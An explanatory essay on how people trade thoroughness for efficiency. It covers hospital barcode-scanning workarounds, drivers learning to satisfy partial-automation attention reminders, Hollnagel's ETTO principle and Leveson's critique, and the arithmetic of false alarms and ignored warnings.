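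More recent reports describe similar trouble. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* (2026), a study of one site in a British barcoding programme, found that the hardest problem was clinicians who didn't scan at the point of care, or who scanned something after using it, when an alert might come too late. The hospital repeated the training, but one interviewee said that after a few months "it goes back to how it was". On an American burn unit, Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025), in *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, set a goal for each nurse to scan both the wristband and the medicine at least 95% of the time. They reported compliance of 58%, 33% and 50% in the three months before the project, in early 2024. These figures come from a single unit with a known problem, so they can't represent hospitals in general.

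### Reminders to watch the road

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The car can't observe attention directly, so it measures something that usually accompanies attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers adapted to this indirect monitoring in a Tesla. They worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

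The researchers lent a 2020 Model 3 to each of 14 people for a month. None had used partial automation before, and all received about an hour and a half of training. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot relied on sensors that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If they detected none for a while, the car first showed a small icon, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly, all without sound. If the driver didn't respond, the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

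The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which ended at the silent stage. Between the first week and the fourth, these initial reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated reminders fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

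The videos suggest that the drivers had not become more attentive, although the escalations alone could give that impression. The researchers coded the videos from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. Around the initial reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. When drivers took their hands off again after a reminder, they did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

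These figures cover the moments around reminders, not whole trips, so part of the change could come from a shift in when reminders occurred. For instance, drivers who already held the wheel might have learned to turn it slightly, which would leave a larger share of reminders for those who weren't holding it. But this can't explain the whole change, because the number of reminders per mile that started with both hands off the wheel more than tripled. That increase follows from the overall reminder rates and the share of reminders that started with a hand on the wheel, which fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth.

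### Learning the timing instead of paying attention

A driver can get better at predicting when the car's reminders will escalate while getting worse at watching the road, where conditions can change at any moment. When reminders escalated, the silent stage had lasted 13 seconds on average, and a car at 60 mph covers about 350 metres in that time. A driver who reads a phone message and then nudges the wheel has made the required response, but might not have seen a stopped lorry.

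The reminder could draw attention away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before an initial reminder but only 56% of the time during it, mostly because they looked at the central display where the message appeared. They usually responded by nudging the wheel with a hand, but 126 times they used another body part, such as a knee. In 14% of cases they turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which the car also accepted. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" would do just that.

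The drivers may still have been safer with the reminders than without them, because longer lapses of attention carry a higher risk of a crash and the drivers learned to avoid the longest ones. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attentive periods between them have little value. The study had no comparison group without reminders and did not measure the effect on crashes, so it can't show whether the benefit of shorter lapses outweighed the harm of more frequent ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders that start earlier and escalate faster might leave less time for distraction, but they had not tested this.

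*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), another study by the two institutions, compared the same people's driving with and without automation. The researchers lent Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had a system called Pilot Assist, which also required hands on the wheel. The manufacturer updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of their time on major highways the drivers spent on distracting tasks that used their eyes and hands, such as eating or holding a phone.

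| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before the updates) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (after the first update) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (after both updates) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted with it by the end. That fits the idea that people relax as they get used to the automation, but the final column shows how little evidence there is. Group B's figure for the last two weeks comes from just over half an hour of driving by the whole group. Group C used the system much more and was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning.

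The second update had added more urgent colours and sounds to Volvo's reminders, so group C's behaviour suggests that stronger reminders may not be enough. But other factors may have affected that behaviour. The researchers had recruited group C partly because its members did more highway driving, and its training had emphasised the benefits of the automation more than its limits.

### Noncompliance or repair

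A manager can see a workaround as noncompliance and respond by training, reminding or disciplining the person, while a designer can see it as the person's way of making up for something the equipment does badly. Each view fits some of these cases, and sometimes both fit the same action.

In the Tesla study, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the initial reminders. They were holding the wheel as required, but not with enough force for the sensor to detect. When they nudged the wheel, they were compensating for a poor sensor. A driver who nudged it to get back to a phone was making the same movement to avoid a safeguard. That driver's nudge isn't a workaround in the sense used here, because it serves no goal of the driving task.

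In *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, a survey of owners, 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their system as self-driving. These drivers may see no reason to respond to an attention reminder except to keep Autopilot on.

Hospital workarounds more often look like repairs. Koppel and colleagues found none that were malicious, and they doubted that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help much. The relapse after training at the NHS site supports that doubt. But a repair can still be a poor one. Scanning a barcode stuck to a doorjamb gets the medicine to the patient on time, but the wristband stays unreadable for the next nurse, and the hospital has less reason to replace it.

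It helps to ask whether people would stop using a workaround if the obstacle behind it went away. Hospitals can remove many of the obstacles that Koppel and colleagues listed by providing tougher wristbands, reliable batteries, smaller carts and tablets in the doses that doctors order. But these fixes have been slow to reach every hospital. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, still lists missing or unusable barcodes, inflexible software and poor network connections. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology* (2026), pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time when it replaced a manual double-check by a colleague.

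Other obstacles are part of the work itself. Some patients need a medicine immediately, some are asleep, and some are in isolation, where staff have to cover the scanner in plastic that may stop it from reading barcodes. For these cases, a hospital can provide an official exception that keeps as much of the check as possible and leaves an accurate record.

Carmakers can remove the mismatch between holding the wheel and turning it by monitoring the driver with a camera instead. The Subaru system described in IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* checks whether the driver's eyes are open and directed at the road, so nudging the wheel would not satisfy a reminder based on that check alone. Carmakers can also let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers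 engaged*, owners of cars that allow this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These results reflect what owners said they would do, and owners of different cars may differ in other ways.

Even with better sensors, drivers will be tempted to do something else while the car steers. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (2026), Jessica Jermakian of IIHS said that the institute's data showed no safety benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and that people were more likely to be distracted when using them. A camera can detect a driver looking down at a phone, but Mueller and colleagues note that no car on the market can tell what a driver is thinking.

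## The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

A nurse who types in a patient's number instead of wheeling a cart to the bedside saves time but skips part of a check. Erik Hollnagel thinks nearly all work involves such exchanges, and he tries to cover them with one principle, the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO). In *The ETTO Principle* (2013), a set of slides with the same title as his 2009 book, he states that people and organisations almost always have to divide their resources between preparing an activity and doing it.

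### What the principle states

Efficiency here means reaching a goal with as little time, money, materials, staff and effort as possible. Thoroughness means going ahead with an activity only when the conditions are right for it to reach its goal without unwanted side effects. A thorough person checks that the necessary information, tools and skills are in place before starting.

Preparing and acting take up the same limited time. If an electrician has an hour for a job and spends 40 minutes testing circuits, 20 minutes remain for the repair. Hollnagel notes that people who prepare for too long may run out of time to act, neglect other tasks or miss new events. People who prepare too little may overlook something the job depends on, or see only what they expected to see. He concludes that nobody can maximise preparation and action at once, and that no activity can succeed without a minimum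 of each.

Very small time savings can be worthwhile. In one of Hollnagel's examples, air traffic controllers guiding aircraft towards Frankfurt shortened a standard radio call from about 4.7 seconds to 3.0. They left out the words "identified", "cleared" and "approved", but included a local greeting. At peak times more than 50 aircraft arrived each hour, and each needed about 14 calls, so saving one second per call would free more than 11 minutes of radio time an hour. Standard wording helps prevent misunderstandings, so the shorter call presumably makes them more likely, but Hollnagel gives no figure for the added risk.

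The trade-off predates Hollnagel's 2009 book, *The ETTO Principle*. In January 2006, Vinson's blog post *Failures and ETTO* quoted a web page that Hollnagel had written at Linköping University in Sweden. He argued there that the flexibility of human work explains both its efficiency and its failures, and his complaint about hindsight reappears almost word for word in the 2013 slides. The book presented the principle to a wider readership, with accident stories and a long list of everyday rules. According to the publisher's summary, the trade-off removes the need for specialised theories of "human error". Hollnagel later built the idea into Safety-II, his name for an approach that studies how work usually goes right.

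### Everyday rules for skipping a check

Hollnagel's rules are things people say, aloud or to themselves, when they decide that something needs no more attention. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), which reviews his book for hospital staff, lists 17 of them.

| What people rely on | Examples of Hollnagel's rules | When this goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | "It normally works"; "I've done this a million times before" | The danger is rare, or conditions have changed |
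| Another checker | "It'll be checked again later by someone else"; "It's been checked earlier by someone else" | The other person did not check, or checked something different |
| Lack of time as a reason | "We must get this done"; "There's no time to do it now" | The job depended on the step they skipped |
| Resemblance to a familiar case | "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y"; "It looks fine" | An unusual case looks like an ordinary one |

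A few don't fit. "If you don't say anything, I won't either" is more of a pact to keep quiet about a shortcut.

Hollnagel illustrates trust in past success with an accident from a 1931 safety manual. A circular-saw operator lost his thumb because, against instructions, he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick provided. He said he had always worked this way and had never been hurt. He had done similar jobs about 20 times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times. Using the stick added three steps each time: picking it up, placing it on the board and taking it away.

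The operator's experience was evidence, but weaker than it must have felt. If pushing boards by hand injured somebody once in every 1,500 cuts on average, an operator would still have a better than one-in-three chance of making 1,500 cuts unhurt. A danger that causes an injury every three months on average could easily go unnoticed for that long.

Resemblance contributed to an accident during a pushback, when a ground vehicle pushes an airliner away from its gate. Ground crews handle aircraft from many airlines, each with its own procedures, so they often use a general procedure that differs from the official one. The pilots still had the parking brakes on and were waiting for an instruction to release them. The driver saw a thumbs-up and took it as the signal to start. When he felt resistance, he applied more power, and the nose landing gear collapsed.

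### The chemotherapy case

Patient Safety Solutions retells one of the book's longer cases, about a farmer with stomach trouble who put off seeing a doctor to avoid missing the calving season. The oncologist who saw him had 35 other patients that day. The diagnosis was stomach carcinoma, and the clinic scheduled chemotherapy before the final pathology report came back. The farmer wanted to start soon so he would be ready for the hay season, and the oncologist was about to leave for a two-week conference.

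The report apparently arrived before the treatment began. It gave the diagnosis as lymphoma, a different cancer that needs different treatment, but nobody noticed. The farmer received the wrong chemotherapy and died five months later.

Several people had traded thoroughness for efficiency by then:

- The farmer kept up with his work at the price of a later examination.
- The clinic saw more patients in a day, which left less time for each one.
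- The oncologist and the farmer avoided a delay by arranging treatment before the diagnosis was final.
- The pathologist sent the report without also phoning the oncologist about the disagreement, which saved a call.

The report's layout made things worse because it put the oncologist's diagnosis on the front page in large type and the pathologist's on the second page in small type. A busy reader who glanced at the front would have found the diagnosis he expected.

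These labels are easy to attach afterwards, and they do not show which trade-off mattered most. One way to find out is to imagine reversing each trade-off in turn. If the farmer had come in earlier, the clinic could still have treated him for the wrong cancer. A phone call would very probably have exposed the mistake, and so would a rule that a doctor must read the final report before anyone gives the first dose. With that rule, scheduling the treatment early would have been reasonable. Even so, the right treatment might not have saved him.

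### When each person relies on the other's check

The oncologist may have assumed that a pathologist would phone about anything surprising, and the pathologist may have assumed that the oncologist would read the report. The retelling doesn't record what either of them thought, but if both made these assumptions, each was relying on a check that the other wasn't making.

If two people inspect the same work independently and each misses 10% of the errors, one error in 100 gets past both. If the second person trusts the first, looks quickly and misses half of the remaining errors, five in 100 get through. If each leaves the checking entirely to the other, all 100 get through, even though the procedure still lists two checkers.

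Even a completed check can mislead a colleague who relies on it. The crew of a vintage sightseeing plane knew that its fuel gauges were inaccurate, so they measured the fuel by dipping the tanks. Normally the main tanks held most of the fuel and the auxiliary tanks held a 45-minute reserve. One day it was the other way round, and somebody mentioned this at the briefing but did not emphasise it. The pilot needed to know how much fuel was in the main tanks, but asked a technician only whether they had been dipped, and the technician truthfully said yes. Soon after take-off the engines failed, and the crew had to make an emergency landing.

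*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes a hospital case in which nobody made the check. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is one of Hollnagel's sharpest critics, but her case fits his rules well. A new type of operation required a drug beforehand that the nurse had never had to give for similar operations, and nobody told her about the change. The doctor and nurse didn't discuss the drug when handing over the patient, and the electronic record didn't specify who should give it. Everyone thought somebody else was giving it. The same thing happened three times before an investigation using Leveson's methods identified these causes.

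Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task as part of a team than one would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a 2024 paper on pairs of people who inspect images one after the other, summarises earlier findings on when this happens. People are more likely to loaf with a partner who performs well. Researchers had not found loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and people with a poor partner sometimes worked harder to compensate. Relying on a colleague therefore seems fairly sensible, but the second check may be weakest after a very good first checker, because nobody expects that person's rare mistakes.

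### Why shortcuts look like negligence afterwards

Hollnagel's most disputed claim is that success and failure come from the same adjustments, as with the saw operator, who did nothing new on the day he lost his thumb. Hollnagel (2010), in *Resilience Engineering*, explains that time, staff and information are always limited, so people can adjust to conditions only approximately, which is usually good enough but occasionally isn't. He also objects to how people usually assign responsibility. They commonly blame humans for 80% to 90% of failures, but when something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, they rarely ask who was responsible for the 9,999 times it went right.

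Leveson rejects this. She sees no reason for investigators to study how things usually go right, since they already know why drivers normally brake in time and need to find out why a particular driver did not. She is right that an investigator has to look for a difference, because the operator had the same habit on every cut and something else was different about the last one.

Without studying ordinary work, however, nobody can tell whether a habit is dangerous. Suppose that investigators find a shortcut in 80% of accidents. If workers also take it in 80% of the jobs that end well, the shortcut doesn't raise the risk. If they take it in only 40% of those jobs, jobs with the shortcut end in accidents about six times as often as jobs without it. This supports Hollnagel's advice to study everyday work. It also counts against his statement that making such a trade-off is "never wrong in itself",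 because some shortcuts may be much more dangerous than others.

After an accident, the choice looks simpler than it was. Everyone now knows that the second page of the farmer's report was the important one, and reading it would have taken a minute. The oncologist didn't know which page mattered, so a fair estimate of the time needed has to cover reading every page of every report with equal care. Hollnagel says that people are supposed to be both efficient and thorough, or in practice to have been thorough only when efficiency turned out to be a mistake.

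Workers can also get into trouble by following the rules. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, calls this a double bind, because people may stick to a procedure when they needed to adapt it, or adapt it and fail. Woods and Cook observe in *Perspectives on Human Error* that people tend to stop looking for causes once they have found an individual to hold responsible. According to Patient Safety Solutions, Hollnagel's book treats the decision to stop investigating as another trade-off, because investigators also have limited time and money.

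Some criticisms don't depend on hindsight, though. The saw operator had a push stick and instructions to use it, so it was clear before the accident that his method was unsafe. The oncologist's decision to schedule treatment early is much easier to defend.

### Satisficing and the speed-accuracy trade-off

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off overlaps with the older idea of satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. People satisfice when they go through their options only until they find one that is good enough. Simon used the idea to explain how people choose when they lack the information or computing power to find the best option. A doctor who stops looking for a diagnosis once one fits well enough is satisficing.

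Hollnagel's ETTO principle covers more behaviour than satisficing, including skipping a check on a decision already made or leaving that check to a colleague. But satisficing is more exact, because someone who knows a person's threshold and the order in which they will consider the options can predict which one they will choose. ETTO has no equivalent of the threshold.

Quicker decisions tend to be less accurate, a pattern called the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reports it in animals from insects to primates. Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, point out that hasty decisions are often poor and accurate ones are ineffective if they take too long, which is close to Hollnagel's reasoning. They favour models in which the decision-maker collects evidence until the evidence reaches a set limit.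 A higher limit makes decisions slower but more accurate.

*Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (2026) measured this trade-off in 32 rats over more than 514,000 trials. In each trial, a rat saw a series of light flashes on its left and right, and each flash had a 75% chance of being on the side with the reward. The rat could choose a side at any time. Most rats were more accurate when they waited longer.

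Waiting for more flashes makes a judgement more accurate, but the gain shrinks as the wait goes on. If each flash is independent, somebody who goes by the majority will be right 75% of the time after one flash, 84% after three and 90% after five. How long to wait depends on how serious a mistake would be and what else one could do with the time.

Such a calculation is rarely possible in ordinary jobs. A hospital can time how long a nurse takes to give a medicine, but thoroughness has no natural unit, and the errors that a check prevents may be too rare to count. Unlike the rats, people at work can also change the task, negotiate a deadline or ask a colleague for help.

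### Does the principle predict anything?

The central statement is almost true by definition, since when time is fixed, an hour spent on preparation leaves an hour less for everything else. Namahn's *Erik Hollnagel*, a report of one of Hollnagel's talks, says the principle can be applied to any situation. That is part of the difficulty, because it fits opposite choices equally well. Skipping a check can be described as efficiency, and making the check but missing a deadline as thoroughness. The principle would have described the farmer's oncologist just as easily if the oncologist had waited for the final report while the cancer spread.

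Hollnagel's more specific claim in the book, as Patient Safety Solutions summarises it, is that people doing recurrent work will naturally choose the more efficient method as long as their experience suggests that it is safe. This would be false if people kept up checks that never found anything. The claim fits the nurses who typed patients' numbers instead of scanning, but it fits less well those who left the computer trolley outside an infectious patient's room, because they were mainly balancing one danger to patients against another.

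Speed can also be part of safety. *The role of informal dimensions of safety in high-volume organisational routines* (2017) studied how eight British general practices handled test results. Some gave priority to getting each result to the clinician who had ordered the test or knew the patient best, and others to dealing with results quickly. Labelling these priorities thoroughness and efficiency hides the fact that the practices were choosing between two ways of protecting patients.

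To test the idea properly, researchers would name in advance the checks that people are likely to drop, such as those that take time on every occasion, rarely find a problem and seem to duplicate a colleague's work. They could then count how often people skip those checks and see whether that changes with workload. This would be easiest for a single warning, where they can compare the effort of responding with the likely harm from ignoring it. The Patient Safety Solutions reviewer considered ETTO "a great concept looking for a useful application" and thought it would be most useful when a hospital is designing a new process and wants to anticipate how people will behave.

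### Whether better design can improve both

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, argues that safety and productivity do not have to compete, because accidents can do enormous damage to productivity and the most effective safety measures increase it. She calls it a fallacy to claim, as Hollnagel did in one of his later books, that the two compete when an organisation concentrates on preventing bad outcomes. She was criticising his books on Safety-II and did not discuss the ETTO book.

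The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider that a check takes time today but may save much more time next year. Hollnagel himself remarks that efficiency in the future requires thoroughness in the present. But the person who has to make the check may be judged on today's output, and someone else may get the benefit.

*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy* (2020) distinguishes people's capacity to respond quickly and accurately from the balance they choose between the two. A person who slows down to make fewer mistakes has changed only the balance. A clearer display might make the same person both faster and more accurate. Good design can improve both speed and accuracy across a whole job, although people will still have to choose a balance between them.

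Leveson gives the example of tubes that deliver medicines, oxygen or liquid food to patients. If every tube has the same connector, staff can attach one to the wrong line. Connectors with different shapes make this impossible, so nobody needs to spend time on a separate check. Leveson concedes that universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient, but thinks that avoiding accidents may be worth the extra cost.

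*The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off after implementation of electronic medication management* (2020) draws on 44 interviews with doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a children's cancer centre in Sydney, held six months before the centre introduced electronic medication records and two years after. Staff had expected the records to be easier to find and read, which would help with both speed and safety, and they reported that this had happened. But the system also enforced steps such as double-checking medicines, and overall staff felt that it had made the work more thorough but slower. The study recorded staff's opinions, so it cannot show how much time they lost or how many errors they avoided.

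People may skip safety measures that take time when they are busy. Leveson writes that doctors and nurses in outpatient surgery often waive measures such as checklists and pauses before a procedure to keep up productivity. Hollnagel would readily recognise this behaviour, but the two disagree more about what to do next. According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), Leveson thinks that engineers who depend on people's adaptations for safety have not done their job, while Hollnagel's side considers such dependence unavoidable because no design is ever complete. The blog's author agrees with both.

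*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a 2026 study of drug infusions at a veterinary hospital, found that the written procedures did not fit anaesthesia and emergencies, where staff had to work fast. It recommended rewriting the procedures to allow for this, and putting critical information into tools and workflows so that staff would not have to rely on memory. Each area would get its own tools, designed to help staff stay thorough when they had very little time.

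## When ignoring a warning costs less than heeding it

Thoroughness is hard to measure in most work, but it is easier to judge whether a single warning is worth checking. The time a check takes and the harm it might prevent can be roughly estimated, and past records often show how many similar warnings were real. Comparing these figures quite often shows that a person who ignores the warning is not making a mistake.

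### How many warnings are real

The positive predictive value of a warning is the share of times it sounds that a real danger is present. It depends on three quantities. The base rate, p, is how often the danger is present across all occasions when the warning could sound. The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous occasions when the warning sounds. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe occasions when it sounds.

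A real warning requires a danger that the detector catches, which happens on a fraction pH of all occasions. A false alarm requires a safe occasion that the detector gets wrong, which happens on a fraction (1 − p)F. Dividing the real warnings by all the warnings gives:

positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a danger is present on one occasion in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of dangers but also sounds on 5% of safe occasions. Out of 100,000 occasions, 100 are dangerous, and the detector sounds on 95 of them. It also sounds on 4,995 of the 99,900 safe occasions. Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings are real, or about 1 in 54.

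The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 1 in 54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 1 in 51 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 5% | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 5% | 1 in 527 |

Even a perfect hit rate barely raises the share of warnings that are correct, because nearly all the warnings come from the much larger number of safe occasions. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that this share, called the predictive value, is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

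The threshold is the level of a continuous measurement, such as gas concentration, at which a detector gives a warning. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate in the first row to 0.5% and the hit rate to 70%, about one warning in eight would be real, but 30 dangers in every 100 would pass without a warning instead of five. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is for the people who use the detector. According to Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, designers have no guidance on this beyond an assumption that users mind both errors equally.

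### When a check is worth the time

A warning is worth heeding when its predictive value, multiplied by the chance that checking averts the harm and by the size of the loss, exceeds the burden of checking.

Suppose that one warning in 54 is real, and that checking a warning takes 30 seconds and always averts the harm. If the harm is 10 minutes of rework, checking saves an average of about 11 seconds per warning, for a net loss of about 19 seconds. If the harm is eight hours of rework, checking saves an average of about nine minutes per warning, which is well worth the 30 seconds. Checking breaks even when the harm is about 27 minutes of rework, or about 54 minutes if checking averts the harm only half the time.

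A designer can therefore make a warning worth heeding by making it quicker to check, without making it more accurate. In the 10-minute case, a five-second check would save more time on average than it took, so putting the relevant information next to the warning might be enough.

The rule uses averages, which is reasonable for small, recurring losses but less so for a death or a bankruptcy. Most people would accept losing some time on average to reduce the risk of either. People may also have information that the detector lacks. Somebody who has just burnt the toast can discount a smoke alarm, but the same alarm at three in the morning is much more likely to be real. A warning's overall predictive value is a starting point, but people who ignore some warnings and check others may be using better information.

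### When one person checks and another bears the harm

The calculation changes if one person spends the 30 seconds checking and another would do the eight hours of rework. Checking still saves the two of them about eight and a half minutes per warning on average, but the first person loses 30 seconds each time and gets nothing back. Ignoring the warning is therefore better for him and worse for the pair. If he had to do just 6% of the rework himself, checking would save him about as much time as it takes.

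People who issue warnings can have the opposite incentive. In the 10-minute case, a check takes 30 seconds and saves 11. If a safety department is responsible for the harm but other people do the checking, the department sees each extra warning as a gain of 11 seconds, so it has a reason to keep adding warnings that waste time overall. The department may then think the staff are careless, and the staff may think the department is fussy, when both are responding sensibly to their own incentives.

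### Why users reject security advice

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley applied this reasoning to computer security. He argued that users who reject security advice are being reasonable rather than lazy or ignorant, because following the advice takes everyone effort every day and only a small fraction of people would otherwise have come to harm.

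He gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. That averages six minutes per user per year. Even advice that gave complete protection would take more time than it saved if following it took more than about a second a day.

Phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks people into giving away their passwords, hit about 0.37% of users a year by the estimate Herley used. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user a year. A user who spent a minute a day reading web addresses to spot fake sites would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing. The advice also kept getting longer. Users first learned to distrust addresses made of numbers, so attackers registered misspelt names. When users learned to look for misspellings, attackers put the real name in the wrong part of the address.

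Users' effort also mainly protected the banks' money, because banks generally refunded customers who lost money to phishing. Herley put direct phishing losses in the US at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult. He valued an hour of every US online adult's time at $2.6 billion and thought security experts had been treating users' time as free.

Herley's most striking example is the certificate warning, which a browser shows when it can't confirm a website's identity. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites almost never used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones, so by his reckoning practically all the warnings were false alarms caused by legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates.

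A warning that is almost always false can still be useful. Herley suggests that attackers went without certificates because they did not want to set off the warning. If so, the warning was preventing some attacks, even though almost every one that users saw was false. Attackers might have changed their methods to take advantage if they had known that everyone clicked through. Equipment alarms differ in this respect, because a pump fault does not become more common when operators ignore its alarm.

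Herley also adds up scattered seconds as if people could have used them for something else, which is doubtful. He infers from users ignoring the advice that they weigh effort against benefit, but someone who ignored it out of boredom would behave the same way. And his calculations are mostly about consumers who would get their money back. An employee who gives away a password can expose a whole company, so a minute a day following the advice might be worthwhile at work, although the employee personally has little more reason than a consumer to make the effort.

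Herley says that most security advice has some benefit, and he does not encourage users to ignore it. He wants advisers to find out how many people an attack actually harms, rank their advice by importance and withdraw what is out of date.

### The compliance budget

One 30-second check is a minor nuisance, but employees have many rules to follow. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended heavily on the drawbacks and benefits they experienced or expected for themselves. The paper concludes that people will put up with a limited amount of effort, called the compliance budget, and increasingly stop complying beyond that limit. It advises organisations to use this budget where compliance matters most.

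If that is right, a new rule that is worthwhile on its own may still do harm, because staff who have reached their limit will drop an older, more valuable rule to follow it. A security team that assesses each rule separately would not notice this.

Seventeen interviews can show what reasons people give, but not how large the budget is or whether it is fixed. Employees might instead get more annoyed with each new rule. The complaint that security conflicts with productive work does seem to be common. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found it.

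### How people learn a warning's reliability

People decide whether to silence an alarm from experience, and hardly anyone calculates its predictive value first. If a warning is real one time in 54, most of what they experience is false alarms. Someone who checks 20 of these warnings has about a 69% chance of finding no real problem.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop believing a warning after repeated false alarms and respond slowly or not at all. Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal, can look similar but doesn't require any judgement about whether the signal is true. Getty and colleagues found in the laboratory that people respond more slowly when a warning's predictive value is low. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, describes how controllers who often hear false alerts about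 converging aircraft might also come to disregard other alarms that use the same sound, such as the one for an aircraft flying too low.

People who expect false alarms may still respond to some alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so those who expected a quarter to be true responded to roughly a quarter. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

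Probability matching is usually a poor strategy if people can't tell the true alarms from the false ones, because they would do better to check either all of the alarms or none. Suppose that 25 alarms out of 100 are true, that a check takes 30 seconds and that catching a true alarm prevents a loss of 10 minutes. Somebody who checks all 100 saves a net 200 minutes. Somebody who checks 25 at random finds only about six of the true ones and saves a net 50 minutes. If the loss were only one minute, each check would waste 15 seconds on average, so it would be best to check none.

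Matching does the most damage when real dangers are rare but serious. In the example where one warning in 54 is real, the detector catches 95 dangers out of 100, but a person who responds to one warning in 54 at random will act on fewer than two of those 95, on average.

Responding to only some alarms makes sense when people have evidence besides the alarm itself, as they often do outside a laboratory. An experienced nurse who responds to a quarter of the alarms may be choosing the ones that need attention. The response rate alone isn't enough to tell this from guessing.

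### Compliance and reliance

A warning system also gives information when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance from reliance. Compliance, in this narrower sense, means acting when the warning sounds. Reliance means not acting, or not checking for oneself, when it doesn't. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the warning by not worrying about ice while it stays off.

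According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), more false alarms should make people comply less with alarms, and more missed dangers should make them rely less on silence. Earlier experiments had tended to support this pattern. A designer who lowers the threshold to catch more dangers also causes more false alarms, which gives people good reason to trust the silence but less reason to trust the alarm.

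Losing reliance has some benefits. A pilot who doubts the ice warning will watch the engine, which takes attention but may reveal a danger that the detector missed. Losing compliance is harder to make up for, because people ignore the warning when the detector has found something.

An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), made the same distinction. It also found that people did not make the best use of the information from a warning system, whether or not that information was valid. So ignoring a warning can be reasonable under the decision rule, but people don't necessarily ignore the right ones.

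### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where nobody gets hurt. Air traffic control is a harder test. Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and software alerts them when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close.

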